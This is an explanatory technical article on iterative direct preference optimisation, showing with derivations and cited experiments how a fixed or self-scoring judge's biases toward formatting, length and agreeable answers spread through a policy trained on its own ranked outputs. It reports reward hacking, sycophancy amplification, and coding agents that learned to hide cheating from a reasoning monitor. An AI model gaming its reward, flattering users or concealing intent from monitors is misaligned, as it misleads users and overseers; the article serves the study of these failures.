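# Co-adaptation of scorer and policy when a model generates its own preference pairs

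## How does a model train on preference pairs it generates itself?

Preference optimisation comes after a language model has learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate good answers to instructions. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, in the hope that the change carries over to other prompts. Originally, people read both answers and picked one. People are slow and expensive, so developers often have a second model pick instead. Many also have the model being trained write the answers.

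The model trains in a loop in which it writes answers, a *scorer* ranks them, and the ranking is used to update the model before it writes the next batch. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The scorer may be a reward model (a network that predicts human preference as a single number), a language model instructed to act as a judge, or the policy itself. All of these measure quality imperfectly. If the scorer gives extra credit for length and the policy already tends to write long answers, the two have a *shared bias*. Nothing inside the loop flags this bias as a mistake, so the score rises even though the answers may be no better.

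### One round, step by step

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample *k* answers to each from the current policy.
2. Run the scorer on the answers.
3. For each prompt, keep the top-ranked answer as chosen and the bottom-ranked one as rejected, and drop the rest.
4. Update the policy on these pairs.
5. Discard the pairs and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Answers are *on-policy* if they come from the policy being trained or a very recent version of it. *Regeneration* means replacing the pairs each round with new on-policy ones. Picking the worst answer in step 3 seems to matter little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best answer with a random other one worked about as well.

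Step 4 most often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO has the same goal as the older reinforcement-learning methods, which is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Here:

- *x* is a prompt from the set $\mathcal{D}$, and *y* is an answer to it.
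- $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability of that answer under the policy with weights $\theta$.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the policy as it stood before preference training. Some iterative methods reset it to the latest policy each round.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's.
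- $\beta$ sets the price of that movement. Pan and colleagues put the usual range at 0.03 to 0.1, so movement is fairly cheap.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference policy and reweights every answer by its score:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The trouble is *Z*(*x*), the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the score, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. It then borrows the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that one answer beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their scores, with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, hence the same *Z*(*x*), and the term cancels in the subtraction.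 What remains is a loss that needs only the two models and the pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Note that the score itself no longer appears. The only thing the scorer passes on to the policy is which answer came out on top, so a pair with the wrong label pulls on the weights just as hard as a pair with the right one.

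### One prompt through one round

For example, a model might generate *k* = 4 answers to the prompt "Why does ice float on water?", with the invented scores given here. Answer A gives a correct explanation in two plain sentences and scores 0.62. Answer B gives the same explanation with a heading, bullet points and a closing summary, and scores 0.81. Answer C is vague and scores 0.40. Answer D wrongly claims that ice floats because it is colder, and scores 0.15. B becomes the chosen answer and D the rejected one.

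If the reference policy is the policy at the start of the round, both probability ratios begin at 1. The margin, which is the term inside $\sigma$, is then 0, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If, after some gradient steps, the log-probability of B is 4 above its reference value and that of D is 6 below, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. The pair's gradient is also smaller, because its size scales with $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.27.

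The label in this example is right because B is better than D. But B differs from D in being heavily formatted as well as correct, and the loss raises the probability of the whole answer, including its formatting. Answer A would have separated the two properties, but step 3 discarded it. Over many prompts, some of this effect averages out because formatted answers are sometimes wrong, but it does not average out if the scorer rewards formatting itself.

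A theorem of Pan and colleagues makes this more precise. They ask what policy minimises the DPO loss when the labels need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, and they find

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. The policy moves toward whatever is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, whatever the reason for the difference. The exponent is large. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that turns up twice as often among the chosen as among the rejected gains a factor of 2¹⁰, roughly a thousand, over an answer that turns up equally often in both. The theorem assumes that chosen and rejected answers are independent draws, which the best and worst of one batch are only approximately. And real training stops far short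 of the minimum, which, as a separate proof by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, has it, would take an infinite preference dataset to reach. Still, the direction of the pull is clear enough.

### Why regenerate the pairs, and when it fails to help

The original DPO method uses a fixed dataset of answers that typically come from other models, and the policy may never have written anything much like them. Even if it did at the start, the policy changes during training while the dataset does not, so more and more of the pairs compare answers that the policy would no longer give. Pan and colleagues prove that training does not directly raise or lower the probability of an answer that is absent from the data, however good it is. Their result is an idealisation, because all answers share the same network weights and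 changing the probability of one changes the probability of others. Fresh pairs compare answers that the current policy is likely to give.

The argument is good, but the experiments only partly support it. Sun and colleagues trained three models for two rounds each, with every combination of static and on-policy pairs. The static answers came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The same scorer, a ranking model named PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair, so only the source of the answers differed. They measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare a model's answers with reference answers and then corrects for length.

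| Model | Training so far | Win rate before (%) | After static pairs (%) | After on-policy pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | initial model | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| | one static round | 27.7 | 27.8 | 40.6 |
| | one on-policy round | 34.0 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | initial model | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| | one static round | 20.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 |
| | one on-policy round | 13.7 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
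| Phi-2 | initial model | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| | one static round | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| | one on-policy round | 4.2 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 does better with on-policy pairs in every comparison, while Phi-2 always does worse with them and twice ends up worse than before. Zephyr falls in between and does best with a static round followed by an on-policy one. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B behave like Phi-2.

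The likely reason is that the scorer can only choose among the answers the policy writes. When all *k* of them are poor, the chosen one is poor too. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answer mostly determines the result of DPO. In their UltraFeedback experiments, improving the chosen answers while holding the rejected ones at the lowest tier raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Varying the rejected answers while keeping the best chosen ones moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%. Replacing a tenth of the data with pairs whose rejected answers were on-policy added about five points where the chosen answers were good and about two where they were weak.

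Sun and colleagues offer a different interpretation, that a model needs diverse data early on and high-quality data later. To decide when to switch, they have the scorer compare the policy's answers with the static ones and use whichever set wins more often. This test picked the better option in eight of the nine rows above. However, the test, like the rest of the experiment, treats PairRM as ground truth, so a policy that had merely picked up PairRM's biases would pass. The average length of Llama-3's answers did grow by about 29% over two on-policy rounds. The benchmark corrects for length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gain, but the experiment cannot rule out other features that PairRM and the AlpacaEval judge both reward.

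None of this makes fixed pairs a clean alternative. They have a bias of their own, which Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, isolated in an extreme case. They looked at a cheap recipe that needs no judge at all: two models of different sizes answer every prompt, and the larger model's answer always counts as chosen. The problem is that the two models also differ in habits. If $p_c$ is the share of the larger model's answers that show some surface feature, bullet points for instance, and $p_r$ is the share for the smaller model, then guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

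$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, guessing which model wrote an answer from its bullet points is right 70% of the time. More data does not improve this accuracy, because the new pairs have the same difference in bullet-point use.

In the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, the chosen answer was the longer one 81% to 87% of the time, against 55% in a comparison dataset with many generators and a judge. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length gap, but on mathematics problems a simple classifier that saw only formatting could still tell chosen answers from rejected ones, scoring 83% where 50% is chance. It scored 100% for another pair that Curci and colleagues selected as an extreme example. With single-pair training data, the share of pairs on which the policy's implicit reward agreed with the label was about 27% higher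 than with the comparison dataset. But on outside benchmarks, a small OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the comparison dataset and lost 0.1 from the single-pair data.

That comparison changes both the number of generators and the presence of a judge. Curci and colleagues therefore also drew answers from nine models with no judge. This improved the average result for three of four trained models but left it far below the result with judge-labelled data. So generator habits probably explain only some of the shortfall. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style features directly, which would have been a stronger test.

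On-policy sampling removes this problem. Both answers come from the same policy, so $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal until the scorer ranks them, and any difference in style between the chosen and rejected answers must come from the ranking. Part of that difference may be legitimate, since better answers may have more structure. The rest is the scorer's bias, and one cannot tell the two apart by looking at the pairs. Regenerating the pairs therefore removes one source of systematic error but leaves the policy more exposed to the scorer's bias.

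### What happens to the scorer between rounds

The steps above leave open whether the scorer changes, and there are three arrangements in use.

With a *fixed scorer*, the same network ranks the answers in every round, as PairRM did for Sun and colleagues, and only the policy changes. Any flaw in the scorer therefore persists, and each round can push the policy further toward answers that the scorer wrongly prefers.

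A *self-scoring policy* is a model that writes answers and, under a different prompt, judges them. Because the scorer and the policy are the same model, the scorer changes every round along with the policy, whether or not anyone has trained it to judge better.

A *retrained scorer* is a separate reward model or judge that is trained again between rounds on the policy's recent outputs, to keep it accurate on the kind of text the policy now produces. The source of the new labels matters because labels from people, unlike those from the old scorer, can add information that the loop lacks.

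Authors disagree about how much of this to call *co-adaptation*. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, draws the lines most carefully, and separates three processes:

- *Selection-induced concentration* happens when a fixed procedure keeps the highest-scoring outputs of a model that itself stays the same.
- *Fixed-evaluator adaptation* happens when training repeatedly revises the weights, or a prompt, against an unchanged scorer.
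- *Evaluator–policy co-adaptation* requires that someone also revises the scorer in response.

The iterative loop contains the first two of these by construction. Keeping the best of *k* answers is selection, which alone can shift the output distribution only a limited amount. Wahi cites an upper bound of log *k* − (*k* − 1)/*k* on the KL divergence from the original policy, which is about 0.64 for *k* = 4. The DPO step then trains the model to favour the selected answers, and the next round selects from the updated model's outputs. Whether the loop also involves co-adaptation depends on the scorer. Wahi's paper reports no new experiments with language models, so its value lies in distinguishing these processes, which matters in practice because a defence against one may do nothing about another.

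The broader usage appears in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (April 2026). The survey defines reward hacking as raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and explains it with the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which has three parts. *Objective compression* means that a scorer reduces many aspects of quality to one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can receive the same score. *Optimisation amplification* means that training pushes the policy toward answers whose scores don't match their quality, because high scores are easier to get that way. *Evaluator–policy co-adaptation* means that the scorer and policy adjust to each other over time, which often stabilises the scorer's blind spots instead of removing them.

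The hypothesis is more a way of organising the literature than a tested theory, and the survey overstates it in places, as when it calls over-optimisation "a structural guarantee". Wahi's objection seems right: compression makes over-optimisation possible but not inevitable. For example, a scorer that adds the same nonzero constant to every answer's true quality gets every score wrong but still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on its scores does no harm.

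The survey's discussion of co-adaptation is mostly about how a policy adapts after developers improve oversight by retraining the reward model, strengthening the judge or adding a monitor. Its main example is an experiment by Baker and colleagues on coding agents. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught cheating well, but once its verdicts entered the training signal, the agents could learn to cheat without writing down their intent. The experiment shows a policy responding once to a new scorer, but gives little evidence about a scorer and a policy that keep changing each other. Elsewhere Wang and colleagues use the term co-adaptation even more loosely, for a policy that exploits the weaknesses of a judge that never changes. They also discuss updating the scorer alongside the policy as a remedy, but warn that the two can settle on shared shortcuts without outside correction.

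The narrower usage is more helpful, partly because how we can interpret a score depends on whether the scorer changes. In *fixed-scorer adaptation*, the policy changes to suit a scorer that stays the same, so scores from rounds one and five at least come from the same scorer. In *co-adaptation*, the policy and scorer each change in response to the other, so a rise in scores may come from a change in either. A self-scoring policy is hard to classify because each update to its weights changes both policy and scorer, but nobody has revised the scorer in response to its errors.

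## How does regeneration amplify the bias of a fixed scorer?

With a fixed scorer, only the policy changes, so the effect can be calculated by hand. Suppose the scorer measures quality perfectly, except that it adds a bonus *b* to any answer with some feature unrelated to quality, such as a bulleted list. Suppose also that every round of training reaches the exact solution given earlier, which multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(score/β) and normalizes them. How far the feature spreads depends mainly on whether the developer keeps the original reference policy or replaces it each round.

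### How fast a rewarded feature spreads

Let *p* be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that have the feature, and assume that answers with and without it are equally good. All scores are then equal apart from the bonus, and the update gives every answer with the feature an extra factor of exp(*b*/β). Dividing the share with the feature by the share without it removes the rescaling constant:

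$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}.$$

In logarithms, the feature's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), end up *b*/β above those of the reference policy.

If the reference policy never changes, neither does the right-hand side. The developer can regenerate the pairs as often as they like, and the policy will still be heading for the same share. If the developer resets the reference to the latest policy, $p_{\text{ref}}$ becomes the result of the previous round, and after *t* rounds

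$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+t\,\frac{b}{\beta}.$$

A single round with β divided by *t* would give the same policy. Three rounds at β = 0.1 with resets therefore restrain the policy about as much as one round at β = 0.033.

If a feature initially appears in 20% of answers and *b*/β = 1, its odds start at 0.25, and each reset round multiplies them by *e*, or about 2.72.

| Round | Share with fixed reference (%) | Share with reset reference (%) | KL from the round's own reference (reset) | KL from the original policy (reset) |
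|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 40 | 65 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 40 | 83 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The training objective penalises only the distances in the fourth column. They stay small and add up to about 0.3, while the actual distance from the original policy is three times that.

These numbers come from a very small bonus. At β = 0.1, a *b*/β of 1 means a bonus of 0.1, and under the Bradley–Terry model a response with a 0.1 score advantage wins 52.5% of comparisons.

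Real answers also differ in quality, so the assumption of equal scores has to go. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in a feature's share for any fixed score *r* and any reference policy. In the notation used here, it is

$$p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{ref}}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(1-p_{\text{ref}})\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of exp(*r*/β) over the reference policy's answers with the feature, $m_0$ is the same average over those without it, and *Z* is the average over all answers. In the first round of the example this gives 0.16 × 1.718 / 1.344, or about 0.20, which is the rise from 20% to 40%.

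Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), a feature spreads slowly while it is rare, fastest around *p* = 1/2, and slowly again near saturation. A feature that the policy never produces cannot spread. The averages of exponentials give most weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a feature can spread even if it lowers the average score, as long as a few answers with it score extremely well. Small values of β strengthen this effect. Since *t* resets amount to dividing β by *t*, the highest-scoring answers should matter more with every round.

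Shapira and colleagues applied this to sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's belief even when it is false. They took many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then let another model answer freely and kept the highest-scoring of *N* answers. As *N* grew, the rate of agreement rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This confirms the predicted direction for selection, but the experiment involved no training. The results also suggest that an average over prompts could hide much of the damage, because a policy that learned each prompt separately would, over repeated rounds, come to correct users nearly always on most prompts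 and almost never on the rest.

### What resetting the reference does in practice

Resetting the reference to the latest policy is common in iterative DPO. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which proposes merging models from different rounds, describes this as typical and warns of the same problem: if noisy preferences have distorted the latest policy, making it the next reference builds the distortion into the next objective.

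Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They used DPO to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, a trait such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. They then ran further DPO cycles without a scorer, always labelling the latest model's answers as chosen and the initial model's as rejected, as if users always preferred the newest version. Each cycle started from the previous checkpoint and used it as the reference.

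In most settings, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the superstitious trait rose or held steady over the cycles, and in some runs they became extreme. It still rated most answers coherent, although in one run that Roe and colleagues examined closely, the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth cycle. When each cycle restarted from the initial model instead, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and there the growth stopped after the second cycle.

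This fits the derivation, but restarting changes both the reference policy and the starting weights, so the result does not show which of them matters. The formula of Pan and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that the reference explains everything. It implies that the exact minimum of the DPO loss would amplify the trait with or without restarting, because the trait is already more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones in these experiments. The restarted runs probably stayed stable partly because a short training run from the initial model never gets near that minimum.

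### How sampling and hard labels change the growth

The derivation treats each update as if it covered every possible answer, but in practice the policy learns only from the few answers it samples. If none of the *k* answers to a prompt has the feature, or all of them do, the resulting pair cannot teach the policy to prefer it. When each answer has the feature with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed set is

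$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k.$$

If a fraction *p* of the policy's answers have the feature and each prompt gets five answers, the share of prompts with both kinds of answer is about 23% at *p* = 0.05, 67% at *p* = 0.2, 91% at *p* = 0.4 and 5% at *p* = 0.99. A fixed dataset sampled from the initial policy keeps its initial share. If the policy regenerates its answers, a rise in the feature from 5% to 40% quadruples the number of prompts that can push it higher. Near saturation these prompts become scarce, and growth slows. But a developer who repairs the scorer at that point will have trouble reversing the increase, because only one prompt in twenty still produces an answer without the feature. Features that vary by degree, such as length or the amount of bold text, may never run out of useful prompts, since five answers that all contain bold text will still contain different amounts of it.

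For a mixed set, the size of the bonus hardly matters, because the policy is trained only on the ranking. If an answer with a list scores 0.621 and an equally good one without a list scores 0.620, the pair gets the same label as if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1. If the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model with a bonus of 0.1, the answer without the list would win 47.5% of the comparisons, and those pairs would hold the policy close to the moderate shift calculated above. Hard labels remove those opposing pairs, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and only the learning rate and the number of steps limit the margin. The margin of 1 in the earlier example about ice is ten times what a bonus of 0.1 would justify.

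Taking the best and worst of five answers sharpens the contrast further. If all answers are equally good and 20% have the feature, the chosen answer has it in 67% of cases, because one answer with the feature is enough. The rejected answer has it in only 0.03% of cases, because all five must have it. In practice, differences in quality weaken this effect, because the bonus decides the ranking only when the competing answers are otherwise close. Close answers may become more common as training makes the policy's answers more alike. So *b*/β per round is a poor forecast of how fast the feature spreads in real DPO. It may spread faster because the labels are hard, or more slowly because training stops early.

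Sampling more answers also creates more chances for the scorer to err in the policy's favour. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes this argument about iterative DPO for mathematics, where a verifier accepts or rejects each solution. As the number of samples *N* grows, the problems added to the training set are hard ones on which only about one solution in *N* passes, and those passes are more likely to be mistakes. For example, if a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect solutions, about 2% of the accepted solutions are wrong on a problem that the policy solves half the time, but about half are wrong on a problem that it solves one time in fifty.

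### An experiment with a deliberately biased scorer

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) put a known bias into a scorer and measured how much of it reached the policy. To measure the scorer's bias, they took answers with some kind of formatting, made copies without it, and counted how often the scorer ranked the formatted version higher. An unbiased scorer would do so about half the time. On this test, GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold text in 89.5% of cases and lists in about 76%, so the injected biases were not unusual.

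They trained their reward models on UltraFeedback pairs after deleting every sample that contained bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

| Added pairs (% of data) | Preference for bold (%) | Preference for lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
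| 0.35 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40 | – | 79.5 |

Each row shows separate reward models for bold and for lists. The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so about 500 added pairs moved the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and about 100 produced most of that change. The test used 200 pairs per format, so differences of a few points between rows could be noise, but the overall shift is far too large to be.

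The deletions probably made the reward model unusually easy to bias, because they left no other formatted answers in the data to offset the added pairs. An ordinary dataset, in which formatted answers sometimes lose, might require a larger number of biased pairs for the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models to train policies. In the first experiment, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, then trained it on the best and worst of each five in a single run of DPO. All four reward models led to more bold text and more lists, even the one with no added pairs, whose preference for lists was close to neutral. We can't tell from this experiment whether a very slight preference is enough, as the derivation predicts, or whether the formatted answers were better in other ways and the policy learned the formatting along with the quality.

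The second experiment compared training methods. It started from a version of Llama-3-8B that had been trained only to imitate good answers and almost never used bold text. The scorer was a reward model trained with 0.70% bold and 1.40% list pairs. It favoured bold text in 83% of test pairs and lists in 80%. Offline DPO used all 60,000 prompts at once, with answers from the starting policy. Iterative DPO split them into three sets of 20,000 and sampled new answers from the updated policy before each round, so both methods made the same number of requests to the scorer. Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method that samples new answers throughout training and learns from the scores themselves.

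| Policy | Answers with bold text (%) | Answers with lists (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.37 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

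Iterative DPO produced more than six times as much bold text as offline DPO, and noticeably more lists. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the iterative policy already used about as much of both as the offline policy did after 60,000. More pairs from the original policy therefore added little formatting, and the extra formatting came from the two later rounds, which used new pairs.

Sets that mix answers with and without bold text may explain much of this. When 0.37% of answers contain bold text, only about 2% of five-answer sets include one, or roughly 1,100 of the offline run's 60,000 sets. At 4.2%, the rate after the first iterative round, about 19% do, or roughly 3,900 of the 20,000 sets in the second round alone. These figures are rough because they assume the same rate for every prompt, and because Zhang and colleagues measured the rates on the AlpacaEval questions rather than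 the training prompts.

The bias accumulated over three rounds, but more slowly than the log-odds formula predicts in the ideal case of a fixed bonus and repeated resets. If every round had added as much as the first, bold text would have appeared in about 86% of answers and lists in about 80%. The observed values were 27% and 56%. In log-odds, the total increase over three rounds was 1.9 times that of offline DPO for bold text and 1.6 times for lists.

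In each round of iterative DPO, Zhang and colleagues regenerated the preference pairs and also updated the reference policy, because earlier work had found that updating it improved performance. Either change could have caused the additional bias over offline DPO, and the derivation suggests that updating the reference could account for much of it alone. Separating their effects would require another run with regenerated pairs and the original reference. The PPO result weakly suggests that fresh samples matter by themselves, since PPO normally keeps its reference fixed and still produced far more bold text than offline DPO. But PPO's KL penalty started at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, so its policy was also much less constrained to stay near the reference.

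It is hard to say whether the iterative policy was better. Its AlpacaEval win rate was almost 12 points higher than the offline policy's, but AlpacaEval's judge is itself a version of GPT-4, and the benchmark corrects for length but not for bold text or lists. The two DPO policies scored within about a point of each other on GSM8K and MATH, which have mathematics problems with checkable answers, and on HumanEval, which runs the model's code. These benchmarks cover only a small part of what a chat model does, so the iterative policy may still have improved elsewhere.

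Selecting answers without training the policy had a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues used the reward model with both biases to pick the best of *n* answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As *n* grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### Where repeated selection ends up

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove what happens if such a process continues indefinitely. In their model, a generator produces *k* samples, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(*r*), and the next generator learns to imitate the picked samples. The model has no rejected samples or DPO loss, but as *k* becomes large, one round still multiplies each sample's probability by exp(*r*) and rescales, which is the update used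 above with β = 1 and a reset reference. Running *t* rounds gives the same result as one round of KL-penalised training with β = 1/*t*.

With smaller *k* the process is slower, because no sample's probability can grow by more than a factor of *k* per round. In the example with a 20% feature and a bonus of 1, choosing between two answers raises the share to only 27% in the first round, compared with 40% for very large *k*. With *k* = 1 there is no choice, so the distribution does not change. Experiments by Roe and colleagues on plain imitation of a model's own outputs are roughly consistent with this: traits usually persisted or faded, and the rare cases of growth were fragile. One such case failed to recur in any of ten repeats with new random seeds. So training a model on its own text does not reliably make a bias grow unless the loop also includes some preference.

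The main result of Ferbach and colleagues concerns the average and variance of exp(*r*). Let $r_*$ be the highest score that the initial generator can reach. Then in each round

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}]+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The expected reward rises as long as the samples differ in reward, and it rises faster the more they differ. In the limit, every sample has the maximum reward and the reward variance is zero. If the initial generator gives the top-scoring samples positive probability, the process converges to the initial distribution restricted to those samples, which keep their original relative proportions.

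The proof assumes that each new generator fits the selected data perfectly, with unlimited capacity and no sampling error. Real training satisfies this only loosely. The proof also assumes that the reward function *r* never changes and that the initial generator produces samples with rewards arbitrarily close to a finite maximum. For a biased scorer, it matters more that the proof does not require *r* to measure quality, so the "human preferences" in the title are whatever the selector rewards. If *r* is quality plus a small bonus for lists, the top-scoring answers are the best ones with lists. Equally good answers without lists vanish in the limit, however small the bonus.

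Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 images, and a selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. A second run rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, so the reward was not meant to favour any of them. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal.

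Mixing in fixed data limits the drift. When one third of the training data was selected and the rest was real, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a bound on the KL divergence from the initial generator that holds for every round, but only if the selected data makes up less than 1/*k* of the total, where *k* is the number of samples each selection is made from. With five samples, that means under 20%. The iterative DPO loop described earlier doesn't meet this condition, because all of its pairs are selected.

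A more recent result seems at first to contradict all this. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, show that more selection can lower a model's own reward. They agree that for an isolated model more selection raises it. The reversal arises when two models train on each other's outputs and the users of each prefer different things. If the losses are well behaved and the models do not react too strongly to changes in the data, the pair settles at a stable point. There, the effect of increasing the selected share λ of one model's data on its average reward *J* is

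$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\lambda}=\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\,\big\langle \nabla J,\;S\,u\big\rangle,$$

where *u* is the direction in which the selected data alone would move the model, ∇*J* is the direction that most increases its reward, and the matrix *S* describes how the adjustments of both models bend the initial push. Even when *u* points towards higher reward, *S* can turn it the other way.

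The worked example has two dimensions, and only the first counts towards the reward. The selected data push the model by (1, −1), which should help, but after both models adjust, the net effect is (−0.5, −2.5). The example's numbers violate the conditions of the paper's theorem. One eigenvalue of the combined coupling is about −1.64, so repeated training would move away from the stable point. The general claim still holds, because weaker couplings that do converge can also reverse a push.

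It also has some experimental support. In a test with two CIFAR-10 image generators, one selection rule favoured warm colours and the other cool ones. Raising the selected share of the first model's data from 50% to 60% increased its reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it in the setting where that proportion was highest. The rewards were simple functions of hue, so the experiment involved no human selection, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

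In the isolated case, a policy trains only on its own answers, ranked by one fixed scorer, and selection keeps raising the score. The reversal could matter for developers who mix another model's answers into the preference pairs, if that model also trains on the policy's outputs and a different scorer ranks its answers.

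## Why do separate scorers and policies share biases?

The calculations for a fixed scorer assumed that it rewards some feature the policy already produces. Separate models can match in this way because they are usually related. They may start from the same base model, learn from the same preference data, or learn from each other's outputs. A judge also tends to favour text that it finds probable, which is the kind of text that similar models write. If the two models were unrelated, a match would be a coincidence, and many of the scorer's flaws would concern text that the policy rarely writes.

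### A common base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, and training it on preference pairs. If the policy comes from the same language model, the two share whatever that training leaves unchanged.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models keep quite a lot of their base model's value biases. They had ten leading public reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations.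 When one developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, the Llama version gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love".

The same split appears in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assign to these words, even before instruction training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again, and it persisted as they varied the source and amount of data. The experiments used one-word answers, which are very different from ordinary chat, and did not train a policy, but they show that scorers trained on identical labels can still differ.

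### Common preference data and familiar styles

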